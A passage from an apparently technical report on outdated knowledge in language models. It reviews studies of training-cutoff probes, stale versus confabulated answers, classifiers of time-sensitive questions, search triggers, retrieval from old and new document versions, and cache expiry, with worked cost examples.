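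Models carry a signal that a probe could use to place a year before or after the training cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next verb was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the more likely tense changed was on average within ten months of the training cutoff. In one model, OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the hidden state controlled the tense. When the researchers replaced the value along that direction with the value from another year, the verb usually changed to match.

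This signal could explain why the two models score the same question differently. It explains less of the results within one model, where every test question asks about a year after the cutoff.

Hidden states can also carry information about when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model learned about different entities in six successive stages of training. A probe distinguished entities from the earliest and latest stages with over 90% accuracy, including entities the probe had not seen. If developers train on newer text last, a drift probe might use this signal to estimate how old a stored fact is.

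### The day before and the day after a change

Because the model is frozen, the drift probe cannot detect a change of governor. It gives the question about Pennsylvania the same score the day before Josh Shapiro takes office as it does the day after.

The probe can still reach a high AUROC, because AUROC measures ranking. Suppose half of all posts have a 90% chance of changing hands and the other half have a 10% chance. A method that puts every post in the right half, but knows nothing about what later happened, has an AUROC of

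0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The training text contains plenty of information for such a ranking. It can show that Wolf was in his final term, or that a club replaces its coach almost every year. *MuLan* (2024) provides some support for this explanation, since its probes separated changeable facts from unchangeable ones, even for types of fact the probes were not trained on.

The drift labels also give the probe information from after the cutoff. If several posts change hands in one election, the probe can learn the pattern from posts in its training set and apply it to posts in the test set. The labels end in April 2026, so the probe has learned nothing from an election held later that year.

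An operator could realistically use the probe's scores to decide which answers to check first. With 10,000 stored answers and time to review 500, the operator could start with those that score highest. To train the probe, the operator needs access to the model's hidden states and current answers for a sample of facts. The operator also has to update those answers as more facts change to keep the probe useful. Companies that use a closed model through its developer's service usually cannot read its hidden states.

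### Stale and confabulated answers inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish answers like Tuchel from confabulations. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.995. If this result holds up, the probe could help an operator choose the right remedy for each kind of error.

But fame may explain part of the result. A model is more likely to have learned the name of a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain than that of any coach of NK Lokomotiva, so a probe that detected how well known a club is would also separate the two kinds of answer. Putting each fact in only the training set or only the test set does not prevent this, since both sets contain famous and obscure clubs. The samples are also small. A fifth of Qwen's 18 answers of this type is about four, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.76 to 0.98.

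Elbadry and colleagues also investigated why stale answers and confabulations look alike to a user. They measured how much the part of each layer called the MLP raised or lowered the score of the word the model chose. The pattern across layers was closely matched for the two kinds of answer, with correlations between 0.815 and 0.997. They conclude that the model commits to both in the same way, which would explain why its confidence cannot be used to tell them apart.

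The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because correlation compares the shape of two patterns but not their size. If every contribution to a confabulation were half as large, the correlation would still be 1. The outputs also differ in confidence, with average entropies of 1.99 and 2.93.

Another experiment tested whether changing the hidden state could change the answer. For questions about heads of government, Elbadry and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for stale and correct answers. Removing this direction from Llama 2's hidden states changed none of 300 answers. Adding a large amount of it made the stale name less likely in all five models, but did much less to make the correct name more likely. In Llama 2, the stale name's score fell by 3.50 and the current holder's rose by only 0.03. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes were −6.51 and +4.04.

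The same intervention also made correct answers and confabulations less likely. Elbadry and colleagues therefore conclude that this direction reflects competition between possible officeholders and not staleness specifically, which makes it a poor tool for correcting outdated answers.

### Larger models

No one seems to have independently replicated these results yet. Elbadry and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, and they describe the behaviour of the largest models as an open question. Each office in their study also has one holder at a time and a clear date of change, whereas medical evidence can shift gradually.

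Tan, Sun and colleagues found repeated errors in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone will not make consistency a reliable sign of truth. They also trained probes on hidden states to detect such errors, and within one dataset these reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, well above that of semantic entropy. Adding hidden states from a second model raised the score further in every case, because models seldom repeat each other's errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated one. Two models with similar cutoffs may share outdated answers much more often.

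Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, studied what newer and larger models claim to know. They used 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest rate decisions. They asked each model to choose the correct value from a list, then asked again with options that paired each value with a claim either to know it or to be guessing.

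GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that simple guessing rules could not easily predict, compared with about 27% by chance. But it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts, and it chose the right value for 61% of those it said it did not know. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, continued to claim knowledge of facts up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021.

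Past inflation rates and share prices do not change, so a wrong answer in this test is not an outdated one. But the results show that a large model's claims can be a poor guide to when its knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues did not measure entropy or hidden states, so whether a drift probe would work on a model as large as GPT-5 remains untested.

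## Recognising questions whose answers change

A drift probe needs a model's hidden states. Most companies that use a closed model cannot read these, but they can read the questions. If an assistant could tell mutable questions, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania?", from evergreen ones, it could search the web for the mutable ones and answer the rest from its weights.

### Always, never or sometimes

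An assistant has to search to catch changes, but searching for every question makes it slower and more expensive. In 2025, Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the search results.

Searching can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six standard datasets, first without documents and then with retrieved ones. They also calculated the score of an ideal system that retrieves documents only when the model's own answer is wrong. Subtracting the model's score without documents from this ideal score gives the share of answers that the documents corrected, and subtracting its score with documents gives the share they made wrong.

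| Question set | Never search | Always search | Corrected | Spoiled | Ideal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 16.4% |

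Always searching was slightly worse than never searching on TriviaQA and MuSiQue. Nobody can build the ideal system, because it would have to know in advance which answers are wrong. Most of the questions are evergreen, so the gains come mainly from filling gaps in a small model's knowledge rather than replacing outdated facts.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search also made models worse at recognising unanswerable questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models and 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable ones that the models recognised from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation needed per correct response. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*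 (2026), web search made numerical estimates by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro significantly worse, perhaps because those models already knew the subjects well.

### How linguists labelled 4,757 questions

In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, EverGreenQA, to train a program that recognises questions whose answers change. Most of its 4,757 questions came from people testing an AI chat assistant. Because few of those were evergreen, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,449 more. GPT-4.1 also translated the questions, so each exists in Russian, English, French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

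Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen or mutable and wrote or checked its answer. In most subjects they treated a fact as settled if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years, and they used common sense in unclear cases. "What is the total area of Europe?" is evergreen under these rules, and "How old is Mike Tyson?" is mutable.

The boundary between mutable and evergreen questions depends partly on how often an event happens. The linguists' guidelines list "What year was the last solar eclipse?" as mutable, but the dataset labels the year of Mount Vesuvius's last eruption as evergreen, although a new eruption would change it. Unlike a half-life, a two-value label cannot show that one fact lasts for months and another for decades.

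### The classifier's score

Pletenev and colleagues used 3,487 questions to train a small classifier, EG-E5, and kept 1,270 for testing. They report its weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two classes. With P for the share of picks in class c that are right and R for the share of true cases found,

F1(c) = 2PR / (P + R),

weighted F1 = Σ (n(c) / N) · F1(c),

where n(c) is the number of test questions in the class and N is the total. The larger class therefore counts for more.

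| Method | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Random baseline | 0.637 |

EG-E5 scored similarly in every language, from 0.897 in Chinese to 0.913 in English. The comparison with the language models favours it somewhat, because it was trained on thousands of questions labelled under the same rules as the test, while each language model was given only ten examples.

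The random baseline's score of 0.637 suggests that the test classes are unequal in size. If the baseline guesses each class as often as it occurs, its expected score is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the larger class. A score of 0.637 would then mean that p is about 0.76.

Mistaking an evergreen question for a mutable one wastes a search, but missing a mutable question can leave a stale answer. Pletenev and colleagues report twice as many of the first mistake as the second. A score of 0.906 corresponds to roughly 120 mistakes in 1,270 questions, so about 40 would be missed mutable questions. That is about 13% of the mutable questions if they are the smaller class, or about 4% if they are the larger.

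Superlatives caused mistakes in both directions. EG-E5 labelled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" mutable. It also labelled a question about how many works Stephen King has written as evergreen, although he may write more. The right label for such a question depends on whether the person is still alive, which can change after the classifier is trained.

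Questions about recent years were a third source of mistakes. The classifier labelled "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" mutable, although the answer is now fixed. This mistake is useful for a model with a 2023 cutoff, whose training data cannot include the answer and which therefore needs to search anyway. The decision to search must depend on the model's cutoff as well as on whether the answer can change.

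### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask an assistant 1,000 questions, of which 200 are mutable and 800 are evergreen, and 30% of the mutable facts have changed since the model's cutoff. Assume also that the model knew every answer at its cutoff and that a search always leads to the current answer. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question correctly flags 180 mutable questions and wrongly flags 80 evergreen ones, so the assistant runs 260 searches. The classifier misses 20 mutable questions, and 30% of those, or 6, get a stale answer.

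| Policy | Searches | Stale answers | Search fees at $10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 60 | $0 |
| Search when flagged | 260 | 6 | $2.60 |
| Always search | 1,000 | 0 | $10.00 |

With the classifier, the assistant makes about five searches for each stale answer it avoids. Running searches for the remaining 740 questions as well would remove the last six stale answers, at about 123 searches, or $1.23 in fees, each. That is poor value for football trivia but may be reasonable for avoiding an outdated drug dose.

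In practice, searches sometimes fail. If a search led to the current answer only 80% of the time, using the classifier would leave 17 stale answers, 6 from questions it missed and 11 from failed searches. Searching for every question would leave 12. Most of the remaining errors would arise after the search, so a better classifier could not remove them.

### Mutable questions with correct answers

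A classifier of this kind does not show whether a model's answer is correct. When Pletenev and colleagues used only its output to predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on the six question sets, close to chance.

One reason is that most mutable facts have not changed yet. In the worked example, the model's stored answer is still right for 140 of the 200 mutable questions. Another is that a model can fail on an evergreen question simply because the subject is obscure. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 39.9% of the evergreen questions correctly without documents, and 34.4% of the mutable ones, which made up 18% of the set. From these figures, evergreen questions account for 84.1% of the right answers and 80.7% of the wrong ones. Even if every label were correct, its AUROC would be only

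½ + ½ × (0.841 − 0.807) ≈ 0.52.

Pletenev and colleagues explain the result differently. They write that a model is likely to answer an evergreen question correctly, while its success on a mutable question is harder to predict. Their figures do not support the first claim, since Llama got most of the evergreen questions in Natural Questions wrong and answered only 11.3% of those in MuSiQue correctly.

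Old answer keys can also penalise correct answers. Natural Questions gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, so a model that correctly answered Milan in 2025 would have been marked wrong.

Adding the classifier's output to average token entropy, one measure of uncertainty, raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 on SQuAD but left it at 0.59 on Natural Questions.

### Triggers based on confidence

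Adaptive retrieval methods decide for each question whether to search. Many use the model's confidence to decide. Among those that Marina and colleagues compared, FLARE searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold, and Rowen searches when answers are inconsistent across languages and models.

Triggers based on a model's uncertainty are better suited to catching confabulations than stale answers, because a model can give the same stale answer every time it is sampled, which makes the semantic entropy zero. A model's confidence is also only weakly related to whether a question's answer changes over time. Pletenev and colleagues labelled 400 questions, half of which had changing answers, and compared the labels with the perplexity and average token entropy of 11 models. Most of the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.35, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of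 the variation.

Consistency checks also take a lot of computation. On Natural Questions, Rowen needed an average of 29.5 calls to a language model and more than seven retrievals per question. Marina and colleagues tried signals that need no extra calls, such as the type of question and the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Using the type of question alone, their system scored 64.0% on TriviaQA while retrieving documents for only 29% of the questions, compared with 61.0% when it always retrieved them. On Natural Questions, it retrieved documents for 88% of the questions and only matched the score for always retrieving them.

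A subject's popularity could be a misleading signal of whether facts about it have changed. A search trigger that assumes the model knows famous subjects well might skip the search for "Who is the pope?". Several assistants in the European news audit answered that question with the name of the late Pope Francis.

*DynaRAG* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) postpones part of the decision until after a first search. A language model scores how relevant each retrieved page is. If the best score reaches a threshold, the system answers from the pages, and otherwise it requests live data from a specialised service. On the CRAG benchmark, whose facts range from static to changing by the second, the system answered 41.0% of questions correctly, compared with 28.5% for Llama 3 70B alone and 34.2% for the same model with unfiltered web pages.

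These totals combine questions with all speeds of change, so they do not show how much the live data helped with changing facts. A page can also be highly relevant but out of date, such as a 2022 page about Governor Wolf when the question is about Pennsylvania's governor. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that if the system wrongly judges a page sufficient, it does not make the live request, even if the page's text is stale.

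### When commercial assistants search

Anthropic and OpenAI describe in general terms when their assistants search the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and rates, and details of people, organisations or products that might have changed. It answers without searching when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts, mathematics and the fundamentals of science. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information". Users can also start a search themselves.

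Outsiders cannot fully check how these policies work. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes the instructions for some chats with web search turned off, but not for chats with it turned on. A search also does not always reach the live web. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, some organisations use a version of ChatGPT that searches stored copies of pages instead.

A developer can put a single important fact in the system prompt so that the model doesn't have to recognise that the answer may have changed, but this doesn't work for thousands of prices and thresholds. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 named Donald Trump as the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a later training cutoff.

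Researchers can also infer an assistant's search policy from its behaviour. Pletenev and colleagues put their 400 questions to GPT-4o through its website and recorded when it searched. Its searches had a correlation of 0.66 with the linguists' labels and 0.77 with EG-E5's predictions, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for measures of uncertainty. Mutability was therefore the best predictor they tested. But many mutable questions contain words such as "current" or "next", so GPT-4o may have been responding to the wording.

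A later audit, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), supports that suspicion. The researchers gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs, and 200 general questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. The researchers also split the news questions by whether they contained an explicit time cue, such as a year or the word "latest".

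| Model | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small often declined to answer instead of searching. The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the researchers could not reliably tell when those models had searched. Small differences between models mean little, because each model answered each question only once and an instruction discouraged every model except GPT-5 mini from searching unnecessarily. All of these models are older than the ones companies now offer.

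### Questions that hide their dependence on time

"Is an income of €12,200 taxable in Germany?" contains no date and no word like "current". For a single person with no other deductions, the answer changed from yes to no in 2026, when the basic tax allowance rose above that amount. Similarly, a question about the usual dose of a drug reads like a request for textbook knowledge, but a regulator or a guideline committee can change the answer at any time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 a question of this kind about blood lead levels and got an outdated answer.

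EG-E5 made similar mistakes. It labelled "How can maternity capital be used for building a house?" evergreen, although the rules for this Russian family benefit can change. Pletenev and colleagues list errors on how-to questions with a legal or time-sensitive context as a separate group.

The search rates from the audit show how missed questions could concentrate among those without a time cue. Suppose half of the 200 mutable questions in the worked example contain a time cue. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the assistant would miss 2 of the 100 with a cue and 18 of the 100 without one. That is again 20 missed questions and about 6 stale answers, but 5 of those 6 would be to questions that never mention time. At Mistral Small's rates, the assistant would miss 164 of the 200 questions and give about 49 stale answers.

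Even GPT-5 mini's rate may be an overestimate for questions about doses and thresholds. The news questions asked about specific recent events, and unfamiliar details may have prompted a search even without a time cue. A question about a common drug has no such details.

A model that reasons step by step may still not notice that the date is missing. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studied decisions about using tools in situations where the passage of time mattered but was only implied. It found that fewer than 15% of the reasoning texts from Qwen3 models contained words such as "time", "date" or "hour".

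Anthropic's list leaves these cases unclear because a dose could count either as an established fact or as information that might have changed. An operator can resolve this by telling Claude to search for every question about doses, legal duties, fees or official thresholds, however it is worded. Anthropic confirms that a system prompt can make Claude search more readily. If such a rule added 100 searches to the worked example and covered 15 of the 20 missed questions, it would prevent four or five stale answers. That is about 22 added searches per stale answer prevented, compared with 123 when Claude searches every time.

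## Retrieval when old and new documents are both found

A search can return a document that is as outdated as the model's own knowledge. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Many search programs compare texts by their embeddings, and a question about the limit is almost equally close to both versions, so similarity alone cannot show which one is current. If the policy covered the return of purchases, an assistant could still answer "30 days" for any of these reasons:

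- It does not search, and its training text contained only the old policy.
- The search ranks the old version first, and the new one never reaches the model.
- The model receives both versions and uses the old one.
- The model receives the new version but repeats the answer stored in its weights.
- The system reuses an answer that it saved before the change.

Recognising mutable questions prevents only the failure to search.

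### Questions from monthly Wikipedia snapshots

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a large test of retrieval from a collection that contains both old and new documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and listed the sentences that differed. A small language model, trained on sentence pairs that annotators had checked, removed edits that did not change a fact. It was right 96.8% of the time. Another language model then turned each remaining change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. If the fact changed again in a later month, the software updated the current answer and marked the earlier ones as outdated.

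The result is 96,124 questions and a searchable collection of 219,463 documents, with current and past versions of the same articles. Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on a sample of 10,000 questions. They gave the models the current date and the date each document last changed, and instructed them to prioritise the newest information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1. The average score, as a percentage, is therefore the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong or misleading ones.

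Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7, Llama 3.1 8B 40.0 and Qwen 2.5 7B 29.9. A system that declined every question would score 0.

### An outdated passage beside the right one

To measure how much of the loss comes from outdated text, Ouyang and colleagues also gave the models fixed sets of passages. The table compares sets of three passages. The first row has the right passage and two irrelevant ones on a similar subject. In the other rows, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

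| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| One outdated, sorted by relevance | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| One outdated, newest first | 79.5 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| One outdated, oldest first | 54.0 | 40.5 | 52.2 |

Ouyang and colleagues report that an outdated passage lowers performance by at least 20%, even when the correct passage is also present. When passages were sorted by relevance, the drop was 22 to 39 points. The drop depends on passage order, however, and Llama 70B lost only 9 points when the newest passage came first. Qwen did best with the newest passage last. With the newest first and more irrelevant passages, its score fell to −2.8, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The same date order can therefore help one model and harm another.

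The scoring also makes the drop look larger than the loss of correct answers. When a right answer becomes a wrong one, its score falls by 2, from 1 to −1. With passages sorted by relevance, Llama 70B's share of correct answers fell from 93% to 81%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 4% to 14%.

In the full test, the results were worst when the search found only outdated passages. The models then tended to give confident wrong answers, whereas they more often admitted that they did not know when the search found neither the right passage nor an outdated one. The scoring favours this result because it scores declining to answer above a wrong answer. The two groups also contain different questions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. Still, it is usually safer for a user if the model admits that it does not know than if it gives an outdated answer.

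A model can correctly label a passage as outdated and still answer the question wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each passage was current. When Llama 70B labelled both the old and the new passage correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it labelled the old passage as outdated but failed to label the new one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong.

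### Ranking by date

A search system can try to remove outdated documents before the model reads them. The search engine in HoH does this by lowering a document's score as it ages. The table shows how often the top five results included the right document and an outdated one.

| Ranking | Right document in top five | Outdated document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 87% | 88% |
| Relevance and date | 70% | 50% |

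Weighting by date removed many outdated documents from the search results, but it also removed some of the right ones. This probably explains part of the gap between Llama 70B's overall score of 51.7 and the 88.7 it reached when given the right passage and no outdated one.

Many systems use a re-ranker to reorder the documents from a first search. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one passage that supports the current answer and fifty that do not. Some of the fifty were out of date, and others came from the current page but did not contain the answer. The score is the average of 1/rank for the supporting passage, multiplied by 100, so a re-ranker scores 100 if it always puts that passage first and 50 if it always puts it second.

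Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the best of the 19 re-rankers on average, scored 66.3 when the question contained a phrase such as "most recent" and 58.5 when only the verb tense implied that the question was about the present. Across all 19, between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages ranked above the right one were obsolete. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers are biased towards older, more detailed text. However, these percentages would also be high without any bias if most of the fifty wrong passages were obsolete, so the scores are better evidence of the problem than the percentages.

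An and colleagues also tested remedies on Qwen3-Reranker-8B. TempRALM, which adds a score for recency, raised the model's result on changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8 but lowered it on stable facts from 60.9 to 40.3. The passages about stable facts had random dates, which made the test especially hard for any method that relies on dates. A better instruction avoided most of the loss on stable facts. A language model repeatedly criticised the re-ranker's mistakes and rewrote the re-ranker's instruction, and one version scored 79.2 on changing facts and 59.4 on stable ones. An operator could also apply date weighting only to questions that a classifier marks as mutable.

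### Publication dates and end dates

A publication date shows when somebody wrote a document but not when its advice stopped applying. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how much this matters with 50 recommendations whose end dates they could confirm from official sources. Each model saw the same old recommendation with two different dates for the question, one while the recommendation was valid and one after its replacement. It then chose between the old answer and the new one. If R is the share of old answers, the measure is

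G = R(while valid) − R(after replacement).

G is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for one that ignores the dates.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low figures for dates alone are not surprising, because nothing in those prompts showed that anyone had replaced the recommendation. A model could have learned this only in training. The large models used an end date almost perfectly when the prompt included one, so a line such as "valid until 1 March 2026" on the old policy would help them more than the date the company wrote it.

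Other dates can mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied the date on which a program fetched a page. Fetching an old page today does not make its contents newer. In one example, the models received two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its correct revision date, and had to name the ice hockey player Jordan Harris's team on 16 July 2025. The version from August 2024 lists him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins.

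Oh and colleagues then swapped only the fetch dates. In the first arrangement, the new version had a fetch date of 16 July, the date in the question, and the old version had 17 July. The second arrangement reversed these dates, which lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, the models' accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when they were told not to use the fetch date to choose between versions.

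### Newer models with two versions of a page

The models in HoH date from 2024, and much newer ones seem better at choosing between two versions. On the 128 pages, the same swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, which could be chance. Prior knowledge does not explain this, because without the pages Astra answered at most 22% of the questions correctly and Claude at most 8%. Oh and colleagues also tested invented companies and projects, which no model could have known about. With more computation for reasoning, Astra and Claude answered every question correctly under both arrangements, while the five open-weight models lost more than 92 points.

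Reasoning before answering may account for part of the improvement. Reasoning reduced the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons step by step, lost 51.8 points.

HoH's scores therefore probably overstate how often the best current models choose the older of two clearly dated versions. They may do so less for the smaller open-weight models that many companies run themselves. Oh and colleagues also gave every version an exact revision date, which many web pages lack, and tested only one way of misleading the models.

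### Documents that contradict the model's memory

A model can also receive a single document that disagrees with its stored answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an inter-context conflict, in which the documents disagree with each other.

Experiments on context-memory conflict have produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers replaced a name in a passage and models kept their stored answer in 47% of cases. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used fluent passages written to contradict the stored answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of text also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages in a third experiment fell back on memory in fewer than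 3.6% of cases.

Facts that change may be the hardest to correct this way. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that models were less likely to follow retrieved text when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the text better than the subject's popularity did. If current models behave the same way, they reject new documents most often where their memory is most likely to be out of date. ChatGPT's answer naming Pope Francis was probably an error of this kind.

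An old document can also cause the opposite error by displacing a correct answer. In their main test, Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 pieces of official advice or rules that had changed in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They first asked each question without a document and kept those that the model answered correctly. They then added a short statement of the outdated advice, with its year. In medicine, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the shares rose to 66% and 75%.

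GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not make clear which prompt it received. If the prompt told it to follow the document, the medical result reflects how closely it follows instructions as much as how well it judges the document.

A developer may instruct a model to trust retrieved documents over its memory so that new documents correct outdated facts. This works when the document is current, but it makes the damage worse when the document is old.

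### Expired pages and answers in a cache

A cache can hold outdated pages as well as outdated answers, and a saved page's fetch date can make it look current even if the page has since changed. Oh and colleagues designed their swap to resemble a system that saved the newer original of a page yesterday and fetches an outdated copy today. They warn that their results do not measure how often live systems make such errors.

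A cached answer is harder to correct. The system reuses it without searching or running the model, so neither better ranking nor a better model can help. The operator has to limit how long the cache keeps an answer, or delete the answer when its source changes.

The half-life formula gives a rough idea of the right limit. Suppose an answer has a half-life h, the cache keeps it for a time L, and users ask for it evenly throughout that time. Averaging the chance of a change, 1 − 2^(−a/h), over all ages a from 0 to L gives the expected share of stale replies:

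1 − (1 − 2^(−L/h)) / ((L/h) · ln 2).

For prices with a half-life of 30 days, keeping saved answers for up to seven days makes 7.7% of replies stale. A limit of one day reduces this to 1.1%, but the system must look up each price seven times as often. The operator needs the half-life of the answer itself, which can be much longer than the fitted half-life of a web page. For tax figures that change every January, the operator can delete all saved answers on 31 December.

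### Conditions under which retrieval nearly closes the gap

Retrieval works very well when the model gets the right document and no competing one. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their medical test with the current advice instead of the outdated advice. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters then each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 questions. Without a document, the models had failed to answer correctly 186 times in total. With the current advice, they answered correctly in 184 of those cases and still got every question right that they had answered correctly before. This is a larger gain than GPT-4 made with the attached hepatitis B guideline, though here the advice was a single clear statement and the prompt told the models to follow it.

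Retrieval can also correct answers based on outdated plans. *HiFi-RAG* (2025) describes a model with a January 2025 cutoff that relied on the old schedule when asked whether the Artemis II moon mission had launched in 2025. With retrieved pages, the system correctly answered that NASA had delayed the mission.

When a collection contains many versions of a document, the system has to choose one before the model answers. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested a system for doing this on 34 pieces of software documentation. It records which files are versions of the same document, the order in which they appeared, and what changed between them. When a question names a version, the system searches only that version's text. With the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, it answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58 for ordinary retrieval. On the 20 questions about the content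 of a named version, it answered 100% correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval.

The system did worse when it had to work out a change that no list of changes mentioned, answering six of ten questions correctly. It also needs a capable model. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 55 of the 100 questions correctly, only eight more than ordinary retrieval. Most users who ask about a return policy do not name a version, so the system must assume that they want the current one.

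Simply selecting documents by date can also work, if the dates are right. When Oh and colleagues gave the open-weight models only the latest version available on the date in the question, accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points. In an idealised test by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned 16 of 66 correct answers without a rule favouring newer documents, and none with it.

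The gain was much smaller in a more realistic test, where each current document competed with two outdated ones. With a re-ranker that combined relevance and date, the share of correct answers that the models lost fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but it was still more than half. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document. Özer and Yıldız also warn that when retrieved passages conflict, models that use them can do worse than models given no documents.

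A company that controls its own document collection can add a new return policy on the day it takes effect, mark the old one with an end date, and exclude the old one from searches about current purchases. The same approach works for statutes and guidelines with official dates. But a web search operator cannot remove old pages from other people's sites and often cannot tell when their contents stopped being true.

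Tests on the live web do not necessarily measure this problem. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests whether models can find recent news through several rounds of searching, but its rules for writing questions exclude facts likely to change. A high score would show that an assistant can find new information, but not that it would choose today's price over last year's.

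## Updating the model itself

Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model can still give its old answer when a search fails or when it doesn't use the search results. A developer can also put newer facts into the weights by training a new model from scratch, training the existing model further on newer text, or editing the weights behind a single answer.

### Retraining and continued pretraining

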